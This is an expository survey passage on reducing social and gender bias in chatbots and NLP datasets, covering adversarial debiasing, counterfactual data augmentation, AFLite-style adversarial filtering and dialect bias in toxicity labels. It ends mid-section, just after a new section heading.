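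No simple rule can sort words into these two kinds, so the researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into numbers and then reconstructs the sentence from them. This one uses 200 numbers for the unbiased gender features and 800 for everything else, including any bias. Two detectors, known as discriminators, predict whether the sentence is about a man or a woman, one using only the 200 numbers and the other only the 800. Training rewards the autoencoder when the first detector succeeds and the second fails. Another pair of discriminators predicts the sentence's ungendered words, and training rewards the autoencoder when those words can be predicted from the 800 numbers but not from the 200.

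The trained autoencoder then splits the chatbot's own replies in the same way, and two new detectors guess the gender from the two parts. The chatbot's combined loss is

L = L_MLE + k₁ L_D1 + k₂ L_D2

L_MLE is the ordinary training loss. The second term is low when the first detector guesses correctly from the unbiased features, which encourages words like "actress". The third term is low when the second detector is unsure:

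L_D2 = p_male log p_male + p_female log p_female

(The paper prints this formula with the opposite sign, which would reward a confident detector, but its explanation matches the version here.)

Suppose the chatbot mentions jealousy mostly when replying to messages about women. The second detector learns this and gives "female" a probability of 0.9, so the third term is −0.33. If the chatbot stops mentioning jealousy, or mentions it equally often when replying to messages about men, the detector gives each gender a probability of 0.5, and the term falls to its minimum of −0.69.

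In each training cycle, the second detector is trained for two steps to find gender, and then the chatbot is trained for two steps to hide it. The chatbot then takes one ordinary training step on exchanges that start with an ungendered message, so that it doesn't get worse at those. The cycle repeats until the chatbot passes the paired-message test on a validation set.

### How the "unbiased" examples limit the method

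The autoencoder learns what counts as acceptable only from a set of supposedly unbiased sentences. For this set, Liu and colleagues collected sentences with words of only one gender and removed those that were offensive, strongly positive or negative in sentiment, or contained a career or family word. This left about 288,000 sentences from Twitter and 58,000 from Reddit. They reasoned that if no bias remains in these sentences, anything in them that reveals gender must be acceptable.

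The filter is too crude to keep all biased replies out of the unbiased set. Sentiment scores run from −1 to 1, and under the 2019 definition only scores above 0.8 or below −0.8 count as strong. The reply about the jealous woman contains no career or family word, isn't offensive, and has one mildly negative word, which is unlikely to bring its score near −0.8. So the paper's own example of bias would probably get into the unbiased set. If jealousy comes up there more often with women than with men, the autoencoder can learn to treat it as an acceptable sign of gender. The same is true of housework, since neither "cooking" nor "cleaning" is on the word lists.

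The filter also removes a lot of harmless text. The family list in *Does Gender Matter?* includes "mother", "father", "wife" and "husband", so the filter excludes ordinary remarks about somebody's mother from the examples of acceptable gendered language. The career list contains "surgeon" and "engineer" but also "nurse" and "receptionist". The fairness test uses the same kind of list, so a chatbot scores the same whether it calls a woman a surgeon or a receptionist.

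The researchers point out that anyone with a different definition of bias can build a new unbiased set and train on it, but doing so requires a filter that can already recognize that bias.

The separation was incomplete even by the paper's own definition. On Twitter, a simple classifier trained afterward guessed the gender correctly 97 percent of the time from the 200 gender numbers and 68 percent of the time from the other 800. On Reddit, the figures were nearly 100 and 60 percent. The paper describes the separation as perfect and the lower figures as slightly better than random guessing, but 68 percent is well above chance if the test sentences were evenly split by gender. A more powerful classifier might also have done better.

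### Results on fairness and quality

Liu and colleagues compared Debiased-Chat with CDA and word-embedding regularization, using 30,000 message pairs from each site. In the table below, BLEU-2 measures how many words and word pairs a reply shares with the real reply. Distinct-2 is the number of different word pairs in a model's replies, divided by the total number of words.

| Model | Offensive replies, Twitter (male / female, %) | Offensive replies, Reddit (male / female, %) | BLEU-2 (Twitter / Reddit, %) | Distinct-2 (Twitter / Reddit, %) |
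|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5 / 22.3 | 21.3 / 27.3 | 2.11 / 2.74 | 2.90 / 0.51 |
| CDA | 30.8 / 32.1 | 38.3 / 52.9 | 1.88 / 2.60 | 1.28 / 0.30 |
| Word-embedding regularization | 24.1 / 24.1 | 48.1 / 48.1 | 2.17 / 2.83 | 1.91 / 0.83 |
| Debiased-Chat | 12.8 / 13.3 | 17.4 / 17.8 | 2.01 / 2.95 | 3.46 / 0.92 |

Debiased-Chat was the only method that made replies less offensive for both genders, and it nearly closed the gap between them. Word-embedding regularization closed the gap completely, but on Reddit it did so by giving offensive replies to almost half of all messages. This result is perfectly fair under the definition, even though women fared much better with the original model.

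The claim that Debiased-Chat is fair needs some qualification. Training continued until the model passed this kind of test, so the training partly ensured a good result. The test also used a tenth as many pairs as the one in 2019, which made it less sensitive. The remaining gap of half a point on Twitter was not significant, but it would have been highly significant over 300,000 pairs. Debiased-Chat also failed on one measure, as its replies on Twitter were strongly positive 3.3 percent of the time for men and 2.9 percent for women, a significant difference (p = 0.008).

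That is still far smaller than the original gap between 12.2 and 4.6 percent. But the model closed most of the gap by being less positive about men, and it became less positive about women too. It also nearly stopped mentioning family, with family words in replies to messages about women falling from 150 to 4 per 1,000 replies.

On BLEU-2, a measure of reply quality, Debiased-Chat scored slightly lower than the original model on Twitter and slightly higher on Reddit, and its replies were more varied on both. The paper's conclusion also calls the replies more engaging, but nobody rated them. In one discouraging example, the original model answered a message about a poor sick boy with "I'm sorry to hear that," while Debiased-Chat answered, "He is a very handsome man." When the message was about a girl, Debiased-Chat said twice that she is a beautiful woman. The researchers present "handsome"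 and "beautiful" as unbiased gender features that the method should encourage. Remarks about a sick child's looks are a poor reply, and none of the fairness measures would detect a chatbot that made them mostly about girls.

### Does CDA give men and women the same replies?

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier methods, including CDA, push a chatbot to give the same reply whichever gender a message mentions, and that this can produce sentences like "he gave birth to a baby". CDA can lead to such sentences, since swapping the gendered words in "she gave birth to a baby" adds exactly that sentence to the training data. But CDA swaps the words in the message and the reply together, so a model should learn to say "he's a great cook" about a man and "she's a great cook" about a woman, rather than give the same reply for both.

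The paper's evidence is two pairs of messages for which the CDA model gave identical replies, such as "I'm not sure what you mean by that." The paper's own fairness results show that this was not the general pattern. On Reddit, the CDA model's replies were labeled offensive for 38.3 percent of male messages and 52.9 percent of female ones. Because a classifier gives identical replies the same label, at least 14.6 percent of the pairs must have received different replies. The claim fits the word-embedding regularization model much better, because its Reddit figures for male and female messages are identical as printed on all five measures. That model also answered the message about the sick boy with "I don't think she is."

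The CDA model did become duller, and its Distinct-2 score on Twitter fell by more than half. On Reddit, it averaged 0.8 career words per reply to messages about a woman, compared with 0.14 for the original model. An average that high suggests that it was repeating a few stock sentences. If the safety classifier flagged one of them, that alone could account for much of the 52.9 percent.

Chance in training may also have affected the results. In 2019, CDA slightly lowered the share of offensive replies on Twitter, but in 2020 it raised the share by more than 40 percent for women and 75 percent for men. The original models were both generative, had nearly the same design and were trained on the same Twitter dataset, yet the 2019 model gave offensive replies about twice as often as the 2020 model. The Z-test accounts for chance in the selection of messages but not for differences between training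 runs, and neither paper reports repeated runs. The 2020 results are therefore weak evidence against CDA in general, and on LIGHT, CDA had slightly raised the quality score.

### RedditBias

*RedditBias* (Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues, 2021) also compared CDA with three other methods, but did not include adversarial learning. The comparison used the smallest DialoGPT, which has 117 million parameters. The researchers searched Reddit for comments that linked a group with a stereotype, and annotators marked the biased ones. A program then swapped the group, turning "everyone knows jews are greedy" into the same claim about Christians.

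This test also uses paired text, but it measures perplexity, or how improbable a sentence is according to the model, and involves no replies. The model counts as biased if the stereotyped versions consistently have lower perplexity than the swapped ones. DialoGPT had a statistically significant bias against Jews and Muslims, each compared with Christians. Its gender bias was in the stereotyped direction but not significant, and its results for race and sexual orientation leaned slightly the other way. Each test used only about 250 phrases, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that there is no bias.

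Three of the four methods add a term to the training loss:

- Language model debiasing makes the model give paired words such as "Muslim" and "Christian" equal probability.
- Attribute distance debiasing makes both words equally similar to a stereotyped word such as "dangerous".
- Hard debiasing removes from the model's representation of "dangerous" whatever distinguishes the two groups.

Only hard debiasing and CDA removed both religious biases. The other two methods each removed one and weakened the other. But the training data were the biased comments themselves, so with CDA the model learned from both "that Muslim is dangerous" and "that Christian is dangerous". This makes the insult equally likely for both groups without making it rarer.

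All four methods also tended to overcorrect where DialoGPT initially had no significant bias. After debiasing, the model associated "criminal" more with "caucasian" and "nurse" more with "father". Barikeri and colleagues conclude that developers should measure bias before and after debiasing.

Debiasing mostly left the model's other abilities intact. One test measured how well the model kept track of what a user had asked for in a conversation, such as a booking. The original model's F1 score was 0.944, and 16 of the 20 debiased versions stayed within 0.005 of that. Two fell to about 0.69: the one that used language model debiasing for race and the one that used attribute distance debiasing for gender. None of the CDA versions scored lower than the original.

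### Adversarial learning in current models

In *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods*, Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher (2026) applied adversarial learning to current models that take speech as input, to keep their answers from depending on whether the user's voice sounds male or female. They attached a gender classifier to the part of the model that processes sound and reversed the classifier's training signal before it reached that part. This trained the classifier to detect gender and the model to hide it. The training needed only 4,000 recordings.

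They also trained a second version of each model to recognize the speaker's gender but answer like the first version unless asked about gender. This "distilled" version is closer to the aim of Debiased-Chat.

The bias test had the models choose which of two words, such as "collaborative" and "independent", better described a speaker. The score is the logarithm of an odds ratio and is zero if the choice does not depend on the speaker's gender. A model that picks the stereotyped word 55 percent of the time for both male and female voices scores 0.40.

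| Model | Gender identified, original (%) | Gender identified, adversarial (%) | Gender identified, distilled (%) | Bias, original | Bias, adversarial | Bias, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 81.5 | 46.0 | 70.4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 99.9 | 54.5 | 99.9 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | 96.4 | 50.8 | 93.4 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Adversarial training reduced bias in all three models, and the two newer ones lost less than four points on a general test of audio understanding. But they retained some gender information, as Debiased-Chat's 800 numbers did. Qwen3-Omni identified gender with close to 50 percent accuracy because it called 95.5 percent of the voices female. Nemotron declined to answer for 37 percent of the voices and correctly identified the gender of 81 percent of the rest.

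The distilled versions of the two newer models were barely less biased than the originals, even though they were the best of many attempts. More than 80 percent of the versions saved during distillation were more biased than the original model. Al Ali and colleagues blame the dataset they used for general audio tasks, which rewards short, confident answers and contains stereotypes. One of its model answers includes the claim that a speaker's female gender contributes to a "nurturing and gentle tone".

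No study seems to have tried Debiased-Chat on a current text chatbot. Newer work on text models uses other methods. For example, *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Zan and colleagues, 2025) uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the less biased of two completions. This method needs no gender detector, but somebody still has to decide which completion is less biased.

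Paired tests have lasted better than the training method. In their 2025 survey, Zhang and colleagues treat them as one of the two main kinds of fairness dataset.

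## Adversarial filtering: removing examples that are too easy to predict

The methods described so far each target a known bias, such as too many kings or a tendency to mention the mall when talking to women. Adversarial filtering doesn't require anyone to identify the bias first. It uses a model to find the examples whose answers are easiest to predict, then removes or replaces them, on the theory that many are easy only because of a flaw in the data. Researchers developed it to deal with annotation artifacts. It can also reduce social bias, but only where a stereotype makes the answer easy to predict.

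### Labels that half the input gives away

The classifier that correctly labeled 67 percent of SNLI's sentences without the captions is called a hypothesis-only classifier, because the field calls the worker's sentence the "hypothesis." Gururangan and colleagues ran the same kind of classifier on MNLI, where it scored 54 and 52 percent on the two test sets. Always choosing the most common label would score 35 percent.

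They then divided SNLI's test examples into an easy group, which this classifier got right, and a hard group, which it got wrong. The best of three models that did read the captions scored 93.4 percent on the easy group and 72.7 percent on the hard one. The model's overall score of 86.5 percent therefore overstated how well it could compare a sentence with a caption.

GPT-4's sentences seem to contain much the same shortcuts as the crowdworkers'. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), two hypothesis-only classifiers trained on the crowdworkers' sentences scored 82 and 88 percent on GPT-4's, higher than on the crowdworkers' own.

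### SWAG: replacing easy wrong answers

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering to build a dataset of 113,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question describes a moment in a video, and the task is to choose which of four endings comes next. In one, a woman on a stage sits down at a piano, and the right answer is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys.

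The right endings came from real video captions. A language model wrote the wrong ones, 1,023 for each question, and the filter chose among them:

1. Give each question a few wrong endings from its pool, and split the questions at random, 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing.
2. Train classifiers on the first part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the second part, find wrong endings that the classifiers easily recognize as wrong, and replace up to two per question with endings from the pool that they find more convincing.
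4. Repeat with a new random split.

Zellers and colleagues deliberately limited the classifiers to stylistic features, such as length and word choice, because an ending can also be easy to reject for being implausible, such as one in which somebody rides a horse using a hose. The classifiers' accuracy began at around 60 percent and fell close to chance. Crowdworkers then checked the endings, and the researchers dropped the generated ones that the workers marked as gibberish, about 9 percent. People answered 88 percent of the finished questions correctly, while the best models of the time scored below 60 percent.

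That gap closed within a year or two. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, list a SWAG score of 86 percent for BERT, a language model released in the same year as the dataset. *HellaSwag* (2019) used the same method to build a harder successor, on which scores rose from 47 to 93 percent. In both datasets, people wrote the right endings and a machine wrote most of the wrong ones, so a good enough model may learn to recognize machine-written text instead of working out what happens next.

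### How AFLite works

AFLite avoids this problem by generating nothing. It only deletes examples from a dataset that people have already written. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WINOGRANDE*, introduced it in these steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model on a small random part of the dataset, then discard that part. For WinoGrande, this used 6,000 of 53,000 questions and a model called RoBERTa.
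2. Use the fine-tuned model to turn every remaining example into a single embedding, which stays the same from then on.
3. Split the examples at random into a training part of fixed size (10,000 for WinoGrande) and a remainder. Train a linear classifier, which simply adds up weighted numbers, on the embeddings in the training part, and have it predict the labels in the remainder. Do this 64 times with new splits.
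4. Give each example a predictability score:

   score = correct predictions for the example / all predictions for the example

Only classifiers that did not train on an example make predictions for it.
5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to 500 per round, as long as their score is at least the threshold (0.75).
6. Repeat from step 3 until a round finds fewer than 500 examples to delete or too few examples remain.

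The method is light because the large model runs only once and the classifiers in the loop are cheap to train.

A small invented example starts with six sentences in the style of SNLI. Each round uses eight splits, each with three sentences for training, and the algorithm may delete two sentences per round. In the first round, each sentence happens to get four predictions. In the second round, four sentences remain, so each split leaves out one, and each sentence gets two predictions.

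| Sentence | Label | Score, round 1 | Score, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is eating. | contradiction | 4/4 = 1.00 | deleted |
| Some animals are outdoors. | entailment | 4/4 = 1.00 | deleted |
| Nobody is sitting down. | contradiction | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| The man is buying a hat. | contradiction | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| The two women have met before. | entailment | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0/2 = 0.00 |
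| Nobody is inside the shop. | entailment | 0/4 = 0.00 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

Three sentences reach the threshold in the first round, but the algorithm removes only the two with the highest scores. The third, "Nobody is sitting down", is no longer easy to predict in the second round, because the classifiers had learned to connect "nobody" with contradictions partly from the sentence about eating, which has been removed. No score now reaches 0.75, so the algorithm stops. The four remaining sentences include one with "nobody" under each label, so the word no longer predicts the label.

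The example also shows why AFLite works in rounds. If it had deleted both contradictions with "nobody" at once, the word would have become a sign of entailment, the kind of new skew that Gururangan and colleagues warned about. AFLite trains new classifiers in each round, so it may detect such a skew if enough examples share it.

In Le Bras and colleagues' formal account, the aim is to find the subset *S* of a dataset, with at least *n* examples, that minimizes

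R(S) = E_T [ accuracy on T of a classifier trained on the rest of S ]

where *T* is a randomly chosen part of *S*. In words, learning from one part of the data should help as little as possible with the other part. Checking every possible subset would take far too long, so AFLite approximates the answer by deleting the most predictable examples first.

### WinoGrande

WinoGrande's questions ask who or what a sentence refers to. In one, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, and the question is which of them had less time to get ready for school. Crowdworkers wrote most questions in pairs that differ by a word or so. Changing "less" to "more" in this example changes the answer from Robert to Samuel.

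AFLite cut about 47,000 questions to 12,282. In one deleted question, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones because one of them was weak, and the model has to pick which one. It can do so by matching the negative word "weak" to the less flattering description, without knowing anything about climbing. This pattern depends on the relation between two parts of the sentence, so a list of suspicious words would miss it.

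To measure the effect, Sakaguchi and colleagues reduced each question's embedding to a single number and compared the distribution of these numbers for the two possible answers, *p* and *q*, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

The divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical, fell from 2.53 to 0.12 after adversarial filtering. Choosing a random subset left it at 2.51, so the smaller size doesn't explain the drop, and filtering by individual words reduced it only to 2.42. But the researchers measured the divergence in the same RoBERTa embeddings that the filter had used, so a large drop was to be expected, and another model might still find a pattern.

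RoBERTa scored 79.1 percent on the filtered test questions, compared with 94 percent for people. It was trained on about 41,000 questions. AFLite had deleted most of these from the benchmark, but the researchers put them back for training. When RoBERTa was trained on only the 9,248 questions that survived filtering, it did no better than chance, but with 10,234 questions from the combined set, it scored 74.7 percent. The model evidently learned something useful from the deleted questions, even though they were too easy for a test. This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to improve a chatbot by filtering its training data.

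The WinoGrande paper also includes a small check for gender bias using a dataset called Winogender, which tests whether a model is less accurate when a pronoun doesn't match the gender of most people in an occupation. After training on WinoGrande, RoBERTa's accuracy gap was 0.8 percentage points for both female and male pronouns, compared with 1.6 and 0.9 after training on an older set of similar questions. The percentages are consistent with groups of 120 sentences, and if so, the larger improvement is a difference of one sentence. Sakaguchi and colleagues also did not compare filtered with unfiltered training data, so the improvement can't be attributed to AFLite. The instructions to crowdworkers could explain it equally well, since they required questions about people to involve two people of the same gender.

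The best WinoGrande score that Schwartz and Stanovsky list as of 2022 was 90 percent, four points below the human score. Models have improved so much since then that the test is unlikely to distinguish the leading ones.

### Filtering SNLI

Le Bras and colleagues made two filtered versions of SNLI. They used the larger one, with 182,000 of the original 550,000 examples, to test whether filtered training data helps a model with new kinds of examples. They trained RoBERTa separately on this version, the full dataset and a random subset of 182,000 examples, then evaluated all three models on tests that other researchers had built without SNLI's artifacts. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs.

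| Test | Full SNLI | Random subset | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, same words in another order | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS, a run of words from the first sentence | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS, a complete phrase from the first sentence | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| Examples that need world knowledge | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| Stress tests of reasoning | 77.9 | 68.4 | 79.1 |
| Stress tests with typing errors | 79.8 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

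HANS tests whether models compare words and ignore sentence structure. It includes pairs like "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", where the second sentence uses the same words but does not follow from the first. Filtering improved HANS scores a great deal, even though it removed two thirds of the data. The gains were uneven, and scores on examples whose second sentence is a complete phrase from the first varied widely between training runs (a standard deviation of 15 points).

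The differences on the other tests are small. The model trained on the random subset did best on world knowledge, and the one trained on full SNLI did best on typing errors. Training on full SNLI also beat training on the filtered version by almost three points on examples about who did what to whom, and by 1.5 points on sentences with distracting additions. So filtering reduced the model's reliance on word overlap but didn't improve its results on every test.

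Filtering had a similar drawback in an experiment with photographs. An image classifier trained on a filtered 40 percent of the ImageNet collection recognized 10.4 percent of a set of unusually difficult images, compared with 8.5 percent when trained on a random 40 percent and 20.6 percent when trained on the whole collection.

The smaller version of SNLI, with 92,000 training examples, was meant as a harder benchmark, and its test examples are filtered too. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6 percent on the full dataset to 62.6 percent on this version. When trained on 92,000 random examples and tested on unfiltered ones, RoBERTa scored 88.3 percent, so having less training data explains only a small part of the drop. The accuracy of a hypothesis-only version of RoBERTa fell from 72.0 to 48.5 percent.

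That last figure is still well above one in three. This may be partly because the filter left many more neutral examples than contradictions, which makes "neutral" a good guess. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1 to 77.8 percent. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may delete examples that are easy for legitimate reasons.

### Whether a filtered test is a fair one

A filtered test contains the questions that were difficult for a particular model, so the choice of model matters. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 language models to filter the test questions of four datasets, including SNLI and MNLI. They then tested all 18 models on each filtered set.

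Stronger filtering models produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80 and 90 percent on MNLI, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45 percent. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter, and nearly every model dropped several places on the test it had filtered.

Phang and colleagues partly defend the method. When every model scores close to chance, small differences can change the ranking, so some instability is expected from a very hard test. Filtering with several models might also spread the disadvantage more evenly among them, though it would take much more computation. They advise against judging a test's difficulty by the performance of the model that filtered it. Their models were small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, but the same concern applies to any filter that relies on one model.

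Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that an adversarially filtered test can reward a model for differing from the model used to filter it, rather than for being better. Suppose the filtering model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the test keeps the ten it missed. A second model that answers only 80 of the 100 correctly, including those ten, scores 100 percent on the filtered test, while a third that answers 95 correctly scores 50 percent if its five mistakes are all among the ten.

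Questions may also be difficult because they have no clear answer. SNLI and MNLI include five crowdworkers' labels for each test example, and Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters left more examples on which the workers had disagreed. One example that AFLite kept in SNLI describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium, and the sentence "A man giving a speech" is labeled "neutral". Many readers would say that the sentence follows from the description, but a model that gives that answer is marked wrong.

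Phang and colleagues reply that disagreement can be informative if models are tested on predicting how many people would choose each label. A score based on one correct answer can't reflect that information. Disputed examples are an even greater concern for offensive language, where people often disagree about the label.

### What filtering deletes

Easy examples are often valid. The word "animal" helps models predict entailment in SNLI, but as Gururangan and colleagues note, every dog is an animal, and a model has to learn that. Bowman and Dahl make the same point about tests, since a filter can remove every question about a skill that the filtering model has already mastered. A later model could then lose the skill without anyone noticing.

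Schwartz and Stanovsky go further. They argue that too little balancing leaves misleading patterns in the data and that too much leaves nothing to learn from, and they leave open whether there is a workable point in between. They illustrate the problem with a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

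Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the sentiment. A model can still memorize the four pairs, and may then classify "not very good" as positive because the phrase contains "very good". To prevent this, a developer could also balance pairs of words, but then "very good" would have to be negative as often as positive, and a model could learn nothing from the data.

AFLite doesn't go that far, because it stops when no more examples are predictable enough to remove. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that filtering can remove some misleading patterns and improve generalization, but they object to relying on it as a complete solution. RoBERTa scored at chance after training only on filtered WinoGrande questions, which suggests that the danger is real, although 9,248 difficult questions may also have been too few to learn from.

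They also question whether to remove every such pattern. People usually leave most of the context unsaid, and listeners fill it in with what is normally true, for example that somebody who receives a gift is happy. A model needs these default assumptions too, even though they are sometimes wrong.

A predictability score doesn't distinguish stereotypes from ordinary common sense. "People like gifts" and "nurses are women" are both generalizations that often lead to the right answer, so AFLite may delete examples that rely on either. It will also keep a stereotyped example if the stereotype doesn't help predict the label. Somebody still has to decide which generalizations are harmful, although automatic filtering seemed to avoid that work.

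Bowman and Dahl therefore treat social bias as a separate problem. A benchmark built from crowdworkers' text can reward a model for reproducing their stereotypes, since a stereotyped guess will often match the label. They recommend attaching separate bias tests to benchmarks, so that a high score doesn't conceal a model's bias.

### Hard wrong replies in response selection

AFLite scores each example by the share of predictions that are correct, so it needs a label to predict. Some dialogue tasks have labels, including safety classification, where researchers have tested AFLite on toxicity labels. Response selection, the task of picking the real reply from several candidates, also has them because each candidate is either right or wrong.

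Response selection datasets have a well-known artifact because developers usually take the wrong candidates at random from other conversations. If two people are discussing a sick cat and only one candidate mentions a vet, a model can find the right reply by matching topics. Developers usually address this by keeping the conversation and replacing the easy wrong replies with harder ones, which is closer to SWAG's approach than to AFLite's.

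In *PNEG*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write wrong replies that use words from a conversation but don't make sense as an answer. They trained models on these and on random wrong replies, then gave them a random test and a hard test on Persona-Chat. The random test had ordinary wrong candidates. The hard test included a line copied from the conversation, which is on topic but doesn't answer it. The table shows how often a model ranked the right reply first.

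| Wrong replies in training | Random test (%) | Hard test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random only | 81.5 | 31.6 |
| Random, plus replies similar to the right one | 81.4 | 33.8 |
| Random, plus replies found by keyword search | 71.8 | 63.7 |
| Random, plus replies written by GPT-3 | 77.4 | 68.4 |

The model trained only on random replies got more than two thirds of the hard test wrong, so it had relied heavily on words shared between the conversation and the reply. Training with GPT-3's replies more than doubled its score on the hard test but lowered its score on the random test by four points. Lee and colleagues list such losses as a limitation and speculate that they arise because the wrong replies in training differ from those in the test. If so, the models may have learned the opposite shortcut. When wrong replies in training often repeat words from the conversation, a model can learn to score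 such replies lower, which leads to errors when the right reply is the only one on topic.

Lee and colleagues also compared GPT-3's wrong replies with hard ones that crowdworkers had written by hand for another dataset, DailyDialog++. A BERT model scored 67.4 percent on the hard test after training on random replies, 93.7 percent after training on GPT-3's and 95.4 percent after training on the crowdworkers'. Its score on the random test hardly changed. GPT-3's replies were almost as useful when the examples in its prompts came from wrong replies to just nine conversations.

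A cheaper method from *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* (2021) blanks out words in the right reply and has a language model fill the gaps to suit a different conversation. But the altered reply may still be acceptable. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue* (2022), Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues criticize earlier datasets because nobody had checked that the "wrong" replies were wrong.

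Hedayatnia and colleagues took conversations between real users and an Amazon chatbot, collected the replies that its components had proposed, and asked annotators which ones were appropriate. A model trained with these checked wrong replies ranked a suitable reply first 62.8 percent of the time, compared with 53.2 percent when trained with fill-in-the-blank replies and 48.8 percent with random ones. The checked and fill-in-the-blank sets had nearly the same number of wrong replies, so quantity doesn't explain the difference between them. The checked replies did have the advantage of coming from the same chatbot as the test replies. Hedayatnia and colleagues would say this is intentional, since a selection model should train on the kind of mistakes it will encounter in use.

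### AFLite on a dialogue dataset

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation with Contrastive Pre-training and Adversarial Filtering*, applied AFLite to MultiWOZ, a dialogue dataset in which a user asks an assistant to find a hotel or restaurant. They first trained two existing systems on only the most frequent phrases in each conversation, such as "I need to". One system's F1 score for naming the right place or other detail fell only from 35.8 to 34.3, and the other's from 33.8 to 32.7. The systems could apparently do about as well as usual without knowing what the user wanted, although neither had done very well to begin with.

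This is partly because the same answers keep coming up. The ten most common names and details make up about 64 percent of all those in the assistant's replies. If a conversation begins with "I need to", for example, the reply is much more likely than chance to include "Cambridge".

AFLite needs labeled examples, and a whole reply has no label, so Yang and colleagues split the task in two. One model writes a reply with a placeholder for the restaurant's name, and another chooses the name from a fixed list. Choosing the name is a classification problem, so AFLite can delete the conversations in which the name is too easy to guess. The researchers also trained the model to ignore frequent phrases, and they report that the resulting system performed much better than earlier ones on unfamiliar topics and datasets.

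The same division would be hard to make in open-ended conversation, where thousands of different replies could follow "How was your weekend?" and there is no fixed list to choose from. A developer could delete every reply to which a model assigns a high probability, but this would remove replies such as "It was great, how about yours?" and keep typing errors and irrelevant remarks, which are among the least predictable replies.

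Chatbots that write their own replies do rely on misleading patterns, though. In *Less is More*, Feng, Qu and Haffari (2023) had annotators mark which earlier lines in 160 conversations had directly prompted each reply. When they deleted irrelevant lines, BlenderBot's and DialoGPT's replies changed more than when they deleted the same number of relevant ones. On one dataset, BlenderBot's new replies had an average overlap score of 0.86 with its old ones after the relevant lines were deleted, but 0.48 after the irrelevant ones were. To address this, they trained a classifier to recognize the relevant lines and gave the chatbot only those. This method removes parts of each conversation but keeps every example, so a stereotyped reply would stay in the training data.

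These dialogue studies deal with accuracy, relevance and robustness. No study seems to have applied AFLite or hard wrong replies to a dialogue dataset and then measured social bias, which either method could reduce or increase. Suppose many Persona-Chat speakers are nurses whose personas don't specify their gender, and the right reply often mentions a husband. If that association makes the reply easy to pick, AFLite would delete some of these conversations, making the stereotype less common. The fill-in-the-blank method, however, might change "my husband" to "my wife" and label the result a wrong reply. A model trained on enough such examples would learn to reject replies in which a nurse mentions a wife.

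## Adversarial filtering tested on toxicity labels

The closest test of whether adversarial filtering reduces social bias used tweets instead of conversations. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) filtered tweets that crowdworkers had labeled toxic or non-toxic. They then trained classifiers on the remaining tweets and checked whether the classifiers were less biased.

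The test matters for dialogue because developers use similar classifiers to clean chatbots' training data and score their replies. The offensiveness rates reported for LIGHT, BlenderBot and Debiased-Chat all came from classifiers. If a classifier mislabels a group's way of speaking as abuse, cleaning will remove that group's speech, and chatbots that sound less like the group will score as safer.

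### How dialect gets into the labels

Zhou and colleagues were particularly concerned with African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not used by all of them or only by them. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) had examined two collections of tweets labeled by crowdworkers. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The more likely a tweet was to be in African American English, the more likely workers were to have labeled it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in one collection) or abusive (0.35 in the other).

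Classifiers learned from the labels to associate African American English with toxicity. The classifier trained on the first collection flagged 46 percent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9 percent of those in white-aligned English. The classifier trained on the second flagged 26 percent of the non-abusive tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5 percent of those in white-aligned English. Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95 percent and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6 percent, although speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless.

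The correlations alone don't show that the workers were prejudiced, because the collections might contain more abuse in one dialect than in the other. The first collection started from a search for hate speech terms, which could easily have had that effect. Sap and colleagues provided better evidence by showing the same sample of tweets to separate groups of Mechanical Turk workers. Without information about dialect, workers rated tweets in African American English as potentially offensive to someone 42.5 percent of the time. This fell to 33.1 percent when the researchers told workers the dialect and to 30.1 percent when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Since the tweets were identical, the difference came from the raters, though some may only have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

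*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate African American English as more toxic, but that the raters' race made no difference.

### Two filters and an ensemble

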